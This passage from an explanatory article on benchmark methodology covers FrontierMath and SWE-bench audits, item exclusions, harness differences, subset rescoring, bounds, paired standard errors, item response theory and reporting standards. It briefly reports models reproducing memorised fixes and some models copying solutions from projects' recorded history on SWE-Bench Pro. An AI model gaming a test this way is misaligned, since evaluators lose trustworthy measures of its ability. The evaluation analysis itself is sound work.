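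The change in problems probably explains less of o3's drop from 25% to 10% than the other differences do. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved, and 10% on 290 means 29. Suppose the later set contained all the earlier problems except ten that Epoch had made public. Even if o3 had solved all ten, 35 of its 45 solved problems would remain, which is 12% of 290. Its score would fall to 12% only if it solved none of the added problems, and for that they would have to be much harder than the old ones.

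OpenAI also had access to many of the questions. It commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, has the statements and solutions for all but 50. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but it makes the 50 withheld problems a stricter test of OpenAI's models than the other 250. For another company's models, both groups may be equally unfamiliar.

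### Audits that change the item set

A benchmark's items can also change when someone checks them and drops the flawed ones. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, three engineers to a task, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound.

Many of the 500 tasks were still faulty. By early 2026, the best score had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

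In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the task description did not mention. One test called a function named "get_annotation", so a working solution failed if it used a different name for the function. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not include.

Removing the 82 faulty tasks could change a model's score a great deal. For example, a model that solves 404 of the 500 tasks scores 80.8%. Its score on the other 418 would be 96.7% if it had solved none of the faulty tasks, and 77.0% if it had solved all of them.

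GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently from memory. In one, the tests required a setting that the description never named, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

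That recommendation lasted five months. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 as broken, and a separate review by engineers classed 249.

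These counts imply that leading models pass many broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56. Some of these passes probably come from tests that are too lenient and accept an incomplete fix, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark). To pass the other broken tasks, a model would have to guess a hidden requirement or have memorized it.

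Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings without the verdict on each task. Other researchers therefore can't recalculate old scores on only the sound tasks. The two reviews would also have produced different clean benchmarks, one with 531 tasks and the other with 482.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a marketing agency, reports that scores rose for all models and the ranking stayed much the same. We would expect scores to rise, because a correct solution is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. A score from July can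 therefore be higher than one from May even if the model has not improved.

Even a small correction to a benchmark can leave models scored on different versions of it. When Epoch AI fixed the wording of one problem in January 2026, it retested only the models that had scored above 10% on the hardest tier. The weaker models kept their results from the faulty wording. On a tier with 48 private problems, one problem is worth about two percentage points.

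### Which exclusions favour the model being reported

The least worrying way to shorten a test is to draw items at random. MATH-500 is an example. OpenAI's researchers wanted more training problems than the 7,500 in MATH's training set, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into it (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). They chose the remaining 500 uniformly at random and checked that the mix of subjects and difficulty matched the full test.

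A random subset favours no model, but it makes the score less precise. Epoch AI had trouble getting DeepSeek-V3.2 to respond reliably through an outside hosting service, so it tested the model on a random 100 FrontierMath problems. The standard error for a model that solves 20% of the problems is about 4.0 percentage points with 100 problems and 2.3 with 290.

The risk with MATH-500 is different because the enlarged training set includes 90% of the original MATH test. A model trained on that set gets a contaminated score on the full test, so MATH-500, which contains only the remaining problems, is the better test for it.

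Technical failures can raise or lower a score, depending on how the evaluator counts them. Epoch AI marked a FrontierMath answer as wrong if the connection to the model kept failing, which can only lower the score. Grok 4 lost 8 of the 48 hardest problems this way in July 2025. It solved one problem, for a score of 2%, but would have scored 19% if it had also solved those eight. Dropping the failed problems would have raised the score. But if connections tend to fail during long attempts, that score could have been too high, because models probably spend longest on the hardest problems, and those would be dropped most often.

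Removing faulty tasks is reasonable if the same ones are removed for every model. It becomes unfair when the search for faults starts with one model's failures. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, engineers looked only at tasks that gave o3 trouble. They would have missed any tasks that o3 solved because the tests were too lenient, so a corrected benchmark based on that audit would have favoured o3. OpenAI avoided this by retiring the benchmark. Its SWE-Bench Pro audit was more balanced, because the filter covered every task and checked for lenient tests as well as strict ones.

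Leaving leaked items in, by contrast, usually favours the model, so developers have less reason to remove them. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI put an asterisk on GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score in its April 2026 announcement because laboratories had seen signs of memorisation. Anthropic likewise reported in a footnote for Claude Opus 4.7 that screening had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Both companies still published the scores. ARC-AGI keeps one set of its puzzles semi-private, and a score on the public puzzles is not a substitute for one on that set.

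Evaluators also exclude items that a model lacks the ability to process. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, includes questions with pictures, and evaluators often give models that can't process images only the text questions. This is a sensible way to measure what such a model knows, but it overstates how the model would score on the whole exam, because the model would almost certainly fail the omitted questions. The full exam has also changed over time. OpenAI says in its GPT-5 announcement that its scores differ slightly from those it published earlier because the earlier ones came from an older version.

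Exclusions favour a system most when its own designers judge which items suit it, as with the 71 Winograd sentences. Omitting tasks that won't run looks far less suspicious, particularly when the developer lists them, as OpenAI did. Without such a list, an outsider can't tell whether the omitted tasks were broken or just hard.

### Different items or a different test setup

Two models can answer the same items and still have incomparable scores if the evaluators gave them different tools, prompts or numbers of attempts. Comparing results only on the items that both models answered corrects for different item sets, but not for these differences in setup.

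The setup can greatly affect a solver's score. A Winograd solver that Sharma described in 2019 solved 84.2% of WSC285 when people prepared the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand. When a program analysed the sentences instead, the same reasoning method solved fewer than 50%.

Both kinds of difference can affect a single score. OpenAI left 23 tasks out of GPT-5's SWE-bench Verified test and gave the model a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly. The prompt did not help o3. OpenAI omitted the same tasks for both models, so the omission doesn't bias the comparison between them in any obvious way, but the prompt accounts for part of GPT-5's advantage.

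For agents, much of the setup is in the harness, the program that passes a model's commands to the test environment and returns the results. The harness also determines how long the model may work and what happens after an error. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, cites an experiment in which researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. Scores in Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified tests also rose significantly after it improved its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch AI retested the most important models and removed the older results from its default chart.

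The harness can also determine whether a model can cheat. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes the later history before each test, so the models it tests face a harder version of the same tasks.

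Marie compared the tables that four companies published with new models in one week of September 2026. Anthropic reported a score of 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, and Google copied that figure, but Meta reported 68.3%. The gap was wider on AutomationBench, where Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3%. Marie attributes such gaps to some combination of different benchmark versions, harnesses, tools, budgets and scoring rules. The companies disclosed too little to show which of these caused the gaps, so a reader can't tell whether the models attempted the same tasks.

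Some evaluators now choose one setup and use it for every model. The main SWE-bench ranking accepts systems of every kind, from simple loops to programs that make several attempts and review them, but a separate "Bash Only" ranking is meant for comparing models directly. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes running every model on the 731 public tasks with one harness, Terminus 2. This removes most differences in setup but not differences in training, since a model like the one Zou and colleagues fine-tuned has already been trained with Terminus 2.

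## Comparing scores taken on different subsets

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, 300 of them easy and 200 hard. Model A attempts every item and gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, for a score of 70%. Model B's developer tests it on all the easy items but only 50 of the hard ones. Model B gets 85% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones right, so its reported score is 77.1%.

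| Model | Easy items right | Hard items right | Reported score | Score on all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 270 of 300 | 80 of 200 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| B | 255 of 300 | 15 of 50 | 77.1% | 63.0% |

B seems to lead by seven points, although it is worse than A on both kinds of item and would score seven points lower on the full benchmark. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because easy items make up 86% of B's test and only 60% of A's.

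### Rescoring on shared items

The simplest remedy is to rescore both models on only the items that both attempted, which here are B's 350. If A gets 40% of the 50 hard items in that set right, the same rate as on all the hard items, it scores 290 out of 350 (82.9%) and leads B by 5.7 points.

Rescoring puts the two models in the right order, but the size of the gap still depends on the items. A leads by ten points on hard items and five on easy ones, so its lead is larger on the full benchmark, which has a larger share of hard items. An evaluator who knows which items are hard can correct for this by weighting. Applying B's 85% to the 300 easy items and its 30% to the 200 hard ones gives an estimated 63% on the full benchmark. This estimate is accurate only if the 50 hard items B attempted are typical of all 200.

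Rescoring requires each model's result on each item, but developers often publish only the total score. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a common format and a public repository for item-by-item results from different evaluators.

Even a small number of missing results can affect a ranking if they are concentrated in a few models. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, lacks only 1.15% of its outputs, but two models account for nearly all the gaps. One, GPT-5.6 Luna, has no results for six of the 27 workplace-chat scenarios. Recalculating the scores on only the scenarios that all 18 models completed left the top and bottom of the ranking the same, but seven models in the middle changed places.

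The shared set shrinks quickly as more models join the comparison. If ten models each lack a different random 10% of the items, all ten have answered only about 35% of them. Comparing the models two at a time keeps more items, about 81% for each pair, but then each comparison uses a different set.

### Bounds on the full score

If nobody can rescore the models, a reader can still work out the lowest and highest scores that a model could have on the full benchmark. The lowest counts every missing item as wrong and the highest counts every one as right. If a model answers k of n items correctly on a benchmark with N items, its full score lies between

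k / N and (k + N − n) / N

Model B answered 270 of 350 items correctly and skipped 150, so its score on all 500 items would be between 54% and 84%. Model A's 70% lies inside that range, so B's result doesn't show which model is better. The width of the range equals the percentage of items missing, here 30 points. If 10 of the 500 items were missing, it would be two points.

These bounds require no assumption about how hard the missing items are or why they are missing, but narrower ranges do. On a test with four options per question, for instance, we could assume that B would get a quarter of the missing items right by guessing, which would raise the low end to 61.5%. That assumption is reasonable if the developer left the items out to save money, but not if the developer left them out because B didn't answer them.

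### Sampling error and paired comparison

A model that has answered every item still has an uncertain score if the items stand for a larger collection of similar questions. For a score p on n items, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 90.1% on the 273 Winograd sentences has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either way. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

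Whether the formula above gives the right error depends on what the score is meant to show. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of a report from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own items from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The formula suits the wider population but gives too large an error for the benchmark itself, where the only uncertainty is how the model's answers vary between runs. The difference between two models can therefore be significant on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

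The difficulty of items also varies more in some tests than in others. NIST compared two tasks from the reasoning test BBH, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In one, the models read small tables about penguins, and in the other they judged whether arguments were valid. The table questions varied more in difficulty, while the models answered the argument questions less consistently from run to run. Using a few questions in place of the whole task is therefore riskier for the table task, and repeating those questions would not help much.

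Two models that answer the same items can be compared more precisely than their separate standard errors suggest. Suppose one model gets 246 of the 273 Winograd sentences right and another gets 234, a gap of 4.4 points. If the scores are treated as independent, the gap has a standard error of 2.8 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

But most of the sentences are ones that both models get right or both get wrong, and these contribute nothing to the gap. If b is the number of items that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second does, the gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

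√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 18 and c = 6, the standard error is 1.8 points, and the gap is about two and a half times that. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time. Pairing lowers the standard error because the two models tend to fail on the same sentences. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect b to be about 35 and c about 23, and the standard error would be 2.8 points again.

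A leaderboard with many models needs wider margins of error, because some gaps will look significant by chance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a free program that takes a table of items, models and scores, widens the intervals to allow for all the comparisons, and marks groups of models that are statistically tied. The top score also tends to be too high because luck has usually helped put that model in first place, an effect that *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls the winner's curse.

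### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) uses all the answers at once, including those to items that only some models attempted. Psychologists developed it for exams in which people get different questions. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 1. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded answers, leaving out any pair of model and item without an answer.

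The invented example shows how this corrects a subset score. A's scores of 90% on the easy items and 40% on the hard ones imply that its ability is 2.2 above the difficulty of the easy items and 0.4 below that of the hard ones, so the hard items are harder by 2.6. B's 85% on the easy items puts its ability 1.7 above their difficulty, and therefore 0.9 below that of the hard items. The formula then predicts that B would get about 30% of the hard items and 63% of the full benchmark, which is the true figure. The prediction needs B's answers on only the easy items, because A's answers show how much harder the other items are.

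The two-parameter model multiplies θ − b by a discrimination a, which is high for items that sharply separate strong language models from weak ones. On multiple-choice items, the probability of a correct answer also needs a floor, because a language model that knows nothing still gets some items right by guessing. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets the floor at 1/k for an item with k options and at zero for an item with a written answer. With four options, the floor raises the chance that a language model with an ability of 1 correctly answers an item of difficulty 0 from 73% to 80%.

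How much IRT improves on a plain subset score depends on the test. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) predicted models' full scores from random subsets of 16 or 64 questions. They compared the plain subset score, the Rasch model, and their own method, which finds earlier models that gave similar responses. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

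| Method | Medical exam, 16 | Medical exam, 64 | Maths, 16 | Maths, 64 | Translation, 16 | Translation, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subset score | 8.7 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Rasch model | 7.3 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Similar responses | 6.6 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The Rasch model reduced the error by about a sixth on the medical and maths questions but made it much larger on translation. This is probably because the model was designed for answers that are right or wrong, while translations receive a graded score for their overlap with a reference.

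IRT should have a larger advantage when the subsets are not random, as with model B. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports simulations in which simple averages produced worse rankings than IRT as results became sparser and the gaps in difficulty grew. However, the simulated answers came from an IRT model, which favours IRT, so the simulations show how well IRT can work when its assumptions hold.

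### Linking two subsets

IRT can compare models on different subsets only if something connects the subsets. Suppose model C gets 73% of subset X right, while model D gets 50% of subset Y, which shares no items with X. If both subsets have a difficulty of 0, C has an ability of 1 and D an ability of 0. If Y instead has a difficulty of 1, the two models are equally able, and if Y has a difficulty of 2, D is better. All three explanations fit the scores perfectly. Adding the same number to D's ability and Y's difficulty never changes a prediction, so further testing on X and Y separately can't show which model is better.

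A model that answers both subsets can link the scores. If model E gets 73% of X and 50% of Y, then Y is harder than X by 1, and C and D are equally able. Shared items can also link them. If C and D both answer a third group of items, and C gets 73% while D gets 50%, then C is more able than D by 1, and X and Y are equally hard.

The link is only as precise as the shared results. With 40 shared items, C's and D's scores on them would have standard errors of seven or eight points, and this uncertainty affects every comparison that uses the link. According to *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), linking is easier for language models than for people, because the same models can answer every subset, whereas few people would answer a whole bank of questions.

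Shared items also have to be of suitable difficulty for the models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds its scale from a fixed set of anchor items, to which evaluators can later connect new ones. It keeps an item only if at least one model in a reference group gets it right between 20% and 80% of the time, since items that every model always passes or always fails give little information about ability. A much stronger model may still pass nearly all the anchors, which leaves its ability uncertain, so the method generates harder items when needed.

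### Incomplete results in GIM

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) used IRT because the models it tested rarely completed the same items. GIM is a Meta benchmark of 820 problems that combine several kinds of reasoning, such as planning a river crossing under weight limits. Some models can't read images, and others run out of time or return nothing. The share of attempts that failed in this way ranged from 0% to about 13% across 53 configurations (each a model at a particular level of reasoning effort).

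The researchers first estimated the difficulty bⱼ and discrimination aⱼ of every problem from all 53 configurations. Most answers earn partial credit, so they converted each score p to y = log(p / (1 − p)), after a small adjustment that keeps scores of 0 and 1 finite. Leaving aside a correction for lenient and strict graders, a configuration's ability is then

θ = Σ aⱼ(yⱼ + aⱼbⱼ) / Σ aⱼ²

where the sums cover only the problems it answered. In effect, each problem supplies its own estimate of ability, bⱼ + yⱼ/aⱼ, and the formula averages these estimates, giving more weight to problems with high discrimination. A score of 50% makes y zero, for example, so that problem's estimate of the ability is just its difficulty.

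The order of GPT-5.4's two highest reasoning settings depends on how failed attempts are scored. At the highest setting, 2.3% of attempts failed. With failures counted as zero, its average score there was 0.616, just below the 0.620 it got one setting lower. With failures treated as missing, its estimated ability was 1.23 at the highest setting and 1.21 at the lower one. But each ability estimate has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the two settings are statistically tied either way.

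It is also debatable whether these failures should count as missing. Patel and colleagues attribute them to the computing infrastructure, and they found that the higher setting's answers were at least as good whenever both settings succeeded. But they also observe that longer reasoning leads to more time-outs, and someone who pays for an answer and gets none would reasonably call that a failure. Ability estimated from completed answers fairly measures how well the model reasons, while an average that counts failures as zeros is closer to what the user gets.

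To check the scale, the researchers removed one configuration at a time, re-estimated the problems' difficulties from the others, and scored the removed one. No configuration's estimated ability changed by more than 0.063. Estimated abilities correlated at about 0.99 with plain averages, as we would expect when most configurations have answered nearly everything. IRT matters more for the one entry with large gaps, a group of 15 people working with AI who answered only 189 of the 820 problems. Their estimated ability of 1.73 is slightly above the best model's 1.63. The researchers had picked these 15 out of 195 participants for their high scores on the same problems, so the winner's curse probably inflates their estimate.

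### Linking whole benchmarks

Most published results are totals for a whole benchmark, without answers to single items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to these totals, treating each benchmark as if it were one item. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, so that the rest would overlap enough to link the scale.

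The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so the formula predicts it will score 83% on WinoGrande. The University of Antwerp researchers list its actual score as 87.5%. The formula has no floor for guessing. It predicts 50% on WinoGrande at a capability of 0 and less for weaker models, but those models would still score about 50% by guessing, because each question has two options.

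The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this method but uses a different scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to these two. A score of 166 therefore does not translate into questions answered or tasks completed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as the trade-off for combining so many benchmarks. It contrasts the index with the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans.

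New benchmarks are the weakest part of such a scale, because few models have scores on them and most of those scores are low. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) deals with this by first fitting ten established benchmarks, then keeping their values fixed while adding the rest. This prevents a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the comparison between older and newer models.

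Scores that developers choose to report are sparser still. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 of them, which fill only 10.3% of a table of 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations. They predicted rankings on unseen benchmarks slightly better from all the benchmarks than from ten selected ones, so the extra scores are worth keeping. But a developer that reports several versions of one coding test gives coding more influence on its model's estimate. Lin and Lin reduced the weight of benchmarks with similar descriptions and found that the weights have to be calculated separately for each model, from the benchmarks its developer reported.

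Researchers can also use the links between benchmarks to estimate missing scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's approximate score on one benchmark from its scores on a few others. This estimate is enough to decide whether a test is worth running, but a predicted score should not appear in a table next to measured ones.

It is easy to underestimate how many shared models are needed to link scores from two tests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) used six models with scores on both MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro to check whether differences between models were the same size on both tests. The answer depended on the scale. On the IRT scale the differences were almost the same, with a ratio of 0.98, but in plain percentages they were 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro. With six or seven shared models, Costa could reliably detect only distortions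 of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models.

### When the missing items are not random

All of these methods can fail if items are missing because of how the model did on them. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard statistical terms for three situations. Answers are missing completely at random if, for example, a connection occasionally drops. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on things the evaluator has recorded, such as an item's subject. They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing answers themselves.

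IRT can usually handle the first two. Model B's developer left out hard items, but B's results on the remaining ones were typical, so the method recovered the right score. Suppose instead that the developer ran all 200 hard items, of which B solved 60, and reported 50 that included 40 of the successes. B then appears to solve 80% of hard items. Weighting by type gives it 83% on the full benchmark instead of the true 63%, and IRT would also overestimate its score. The simple bounds still hold, since B's 295 reported successes put its full score between 59% and 89%.

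Evaluators can check for signs that missing results bias a comparison. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found that 181 of the 4,576 models on a public leaderboard lacked complete results. The gaps were unrelated to the models' size, publication date or overall performance, so the study dropped those models. Such a check can reveal a bias, but it can't rule one out, because the missing results are unknown. Costa considers random gaps unlikely in public data on leading models, since a company's disclosures depend on its policies.

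### When one scale does not fit every model

IRT with a single ability also assumes that a more able model has a better chance on every item, but models have different strengths. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 models on 5,761 BBH items. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven right answers in total, but OpenBuddy did better on items about adjective order and Smaug did better on a type of logic puzzle. A subset with more items of one type would put the model that is better at that type ahead. No adjustment for difficulty would correct this, because the same item can be harder for one model than for the other.

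A model's score on a subset can even depend on the positions of the right answers. Two small models scored almost the same on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but one scored about 30 percentage points higher than the other when the right answer was A and about 35 points lower when it was C. Two other models were 14 right answers apart, and removing the estimated effect of such position preferences moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

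Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern across benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its overall capability, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. If a SWE-bench score were missing and estimated from the other benchmarks, the estimate would therefore be too low for one company's model and too high for another's.

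Training for a benchmark creates the same problem deliberately. Suppose B's developer trains it on thousands of examples like the easy items, and B now gets 95% of the easy items right but still only 30% of the hard ones. The Rasch model, using only B's score on the easy items, would predict 58% on the hard items and 80% overall. B's true overall score is 69%, just below A's. The link depends on the easy items being equally difficult for both models, and the training made them easier for B only.

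On Ho and colleagues' scale, RoBERTa's 79.1% on WinoGrande after fine-tuning would by itself imply a capability of 1.33, close to the 1.40 of Claude 2.0, a general-purpose chatbot from 2023. Ho and colleagues require results on at least four benchmarks for each model, which makes such an overestimate less likely but would not help if the developer had trained the model for all of them.

Comparing a model's ability on public and private problems can reveal some of this training. Patel and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on GIM's 615 public problems and its 205 private ones and found no systematic advantage on the public set. This was expected, since all the problems had been private until then, but it gives a baseline for later models. A model that has trained on the public problems should do better on them than on the private ones. Practising the general format would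 improve a model's results on both sets, so this comparison would not detect the practice. Comparing that model fairly with others would require giving them all the same training before the test.

### What a score report must state

Official guidance on reporting is recent and voluntary. In January 2026 the US government published draft practices for testing language models. One of the draft's three parts covers analysis and reporting, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network that includes the United States, the European Union and Japan, is meant for outside evaluators. It recommends using the same scoring rules for every model, numbering the versions of each test, and keeping complete logs.

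NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark's items to adjust prompts and settings, and reporting results only on the remaining 20% to 30%. This avoids tuning a model to the items used to score it, but it leaves only 100 to 150 items of a 500-item benchmark for scoring. A score of 70% has a standard error of 3.7 points on 150 items, compared with 2.0 on all 500. Evaluators who divide the items differently will also report scores on different subsets, which is why NAAIMES asks them to document the split.

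Ganhotra proposes a stricter rule for coding benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", and would also apply it to companies' internal tests. The audit trail would accompany the score and include the results of any review of the tasks, any requirements that the tests check but the tasks don't mention, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

Combining these proposals with the calculations above, a score report should give:

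- the version of the benchmark, the number of items in it, the number scored, and a list of the omitted items with the reason for each omission
- the number of right answers, and how the evaluator counted refusals, time-outs and empty responses
- the lowest and highest possible scores on the full benchmark, if any items are missing
- a standard error, and whether it applies to these items only or to similar questions in general
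- the exact version of the model and the service that ran it, with the prompt, tools, reasoning effort, number of attempts and scoring method
- any training on the benchmark's task or on data chosen to resemble it, and the results of contamination checks
- known faults in the items, and a second score without the faulty ones
- the result for each item, under an item number if the questions are private.
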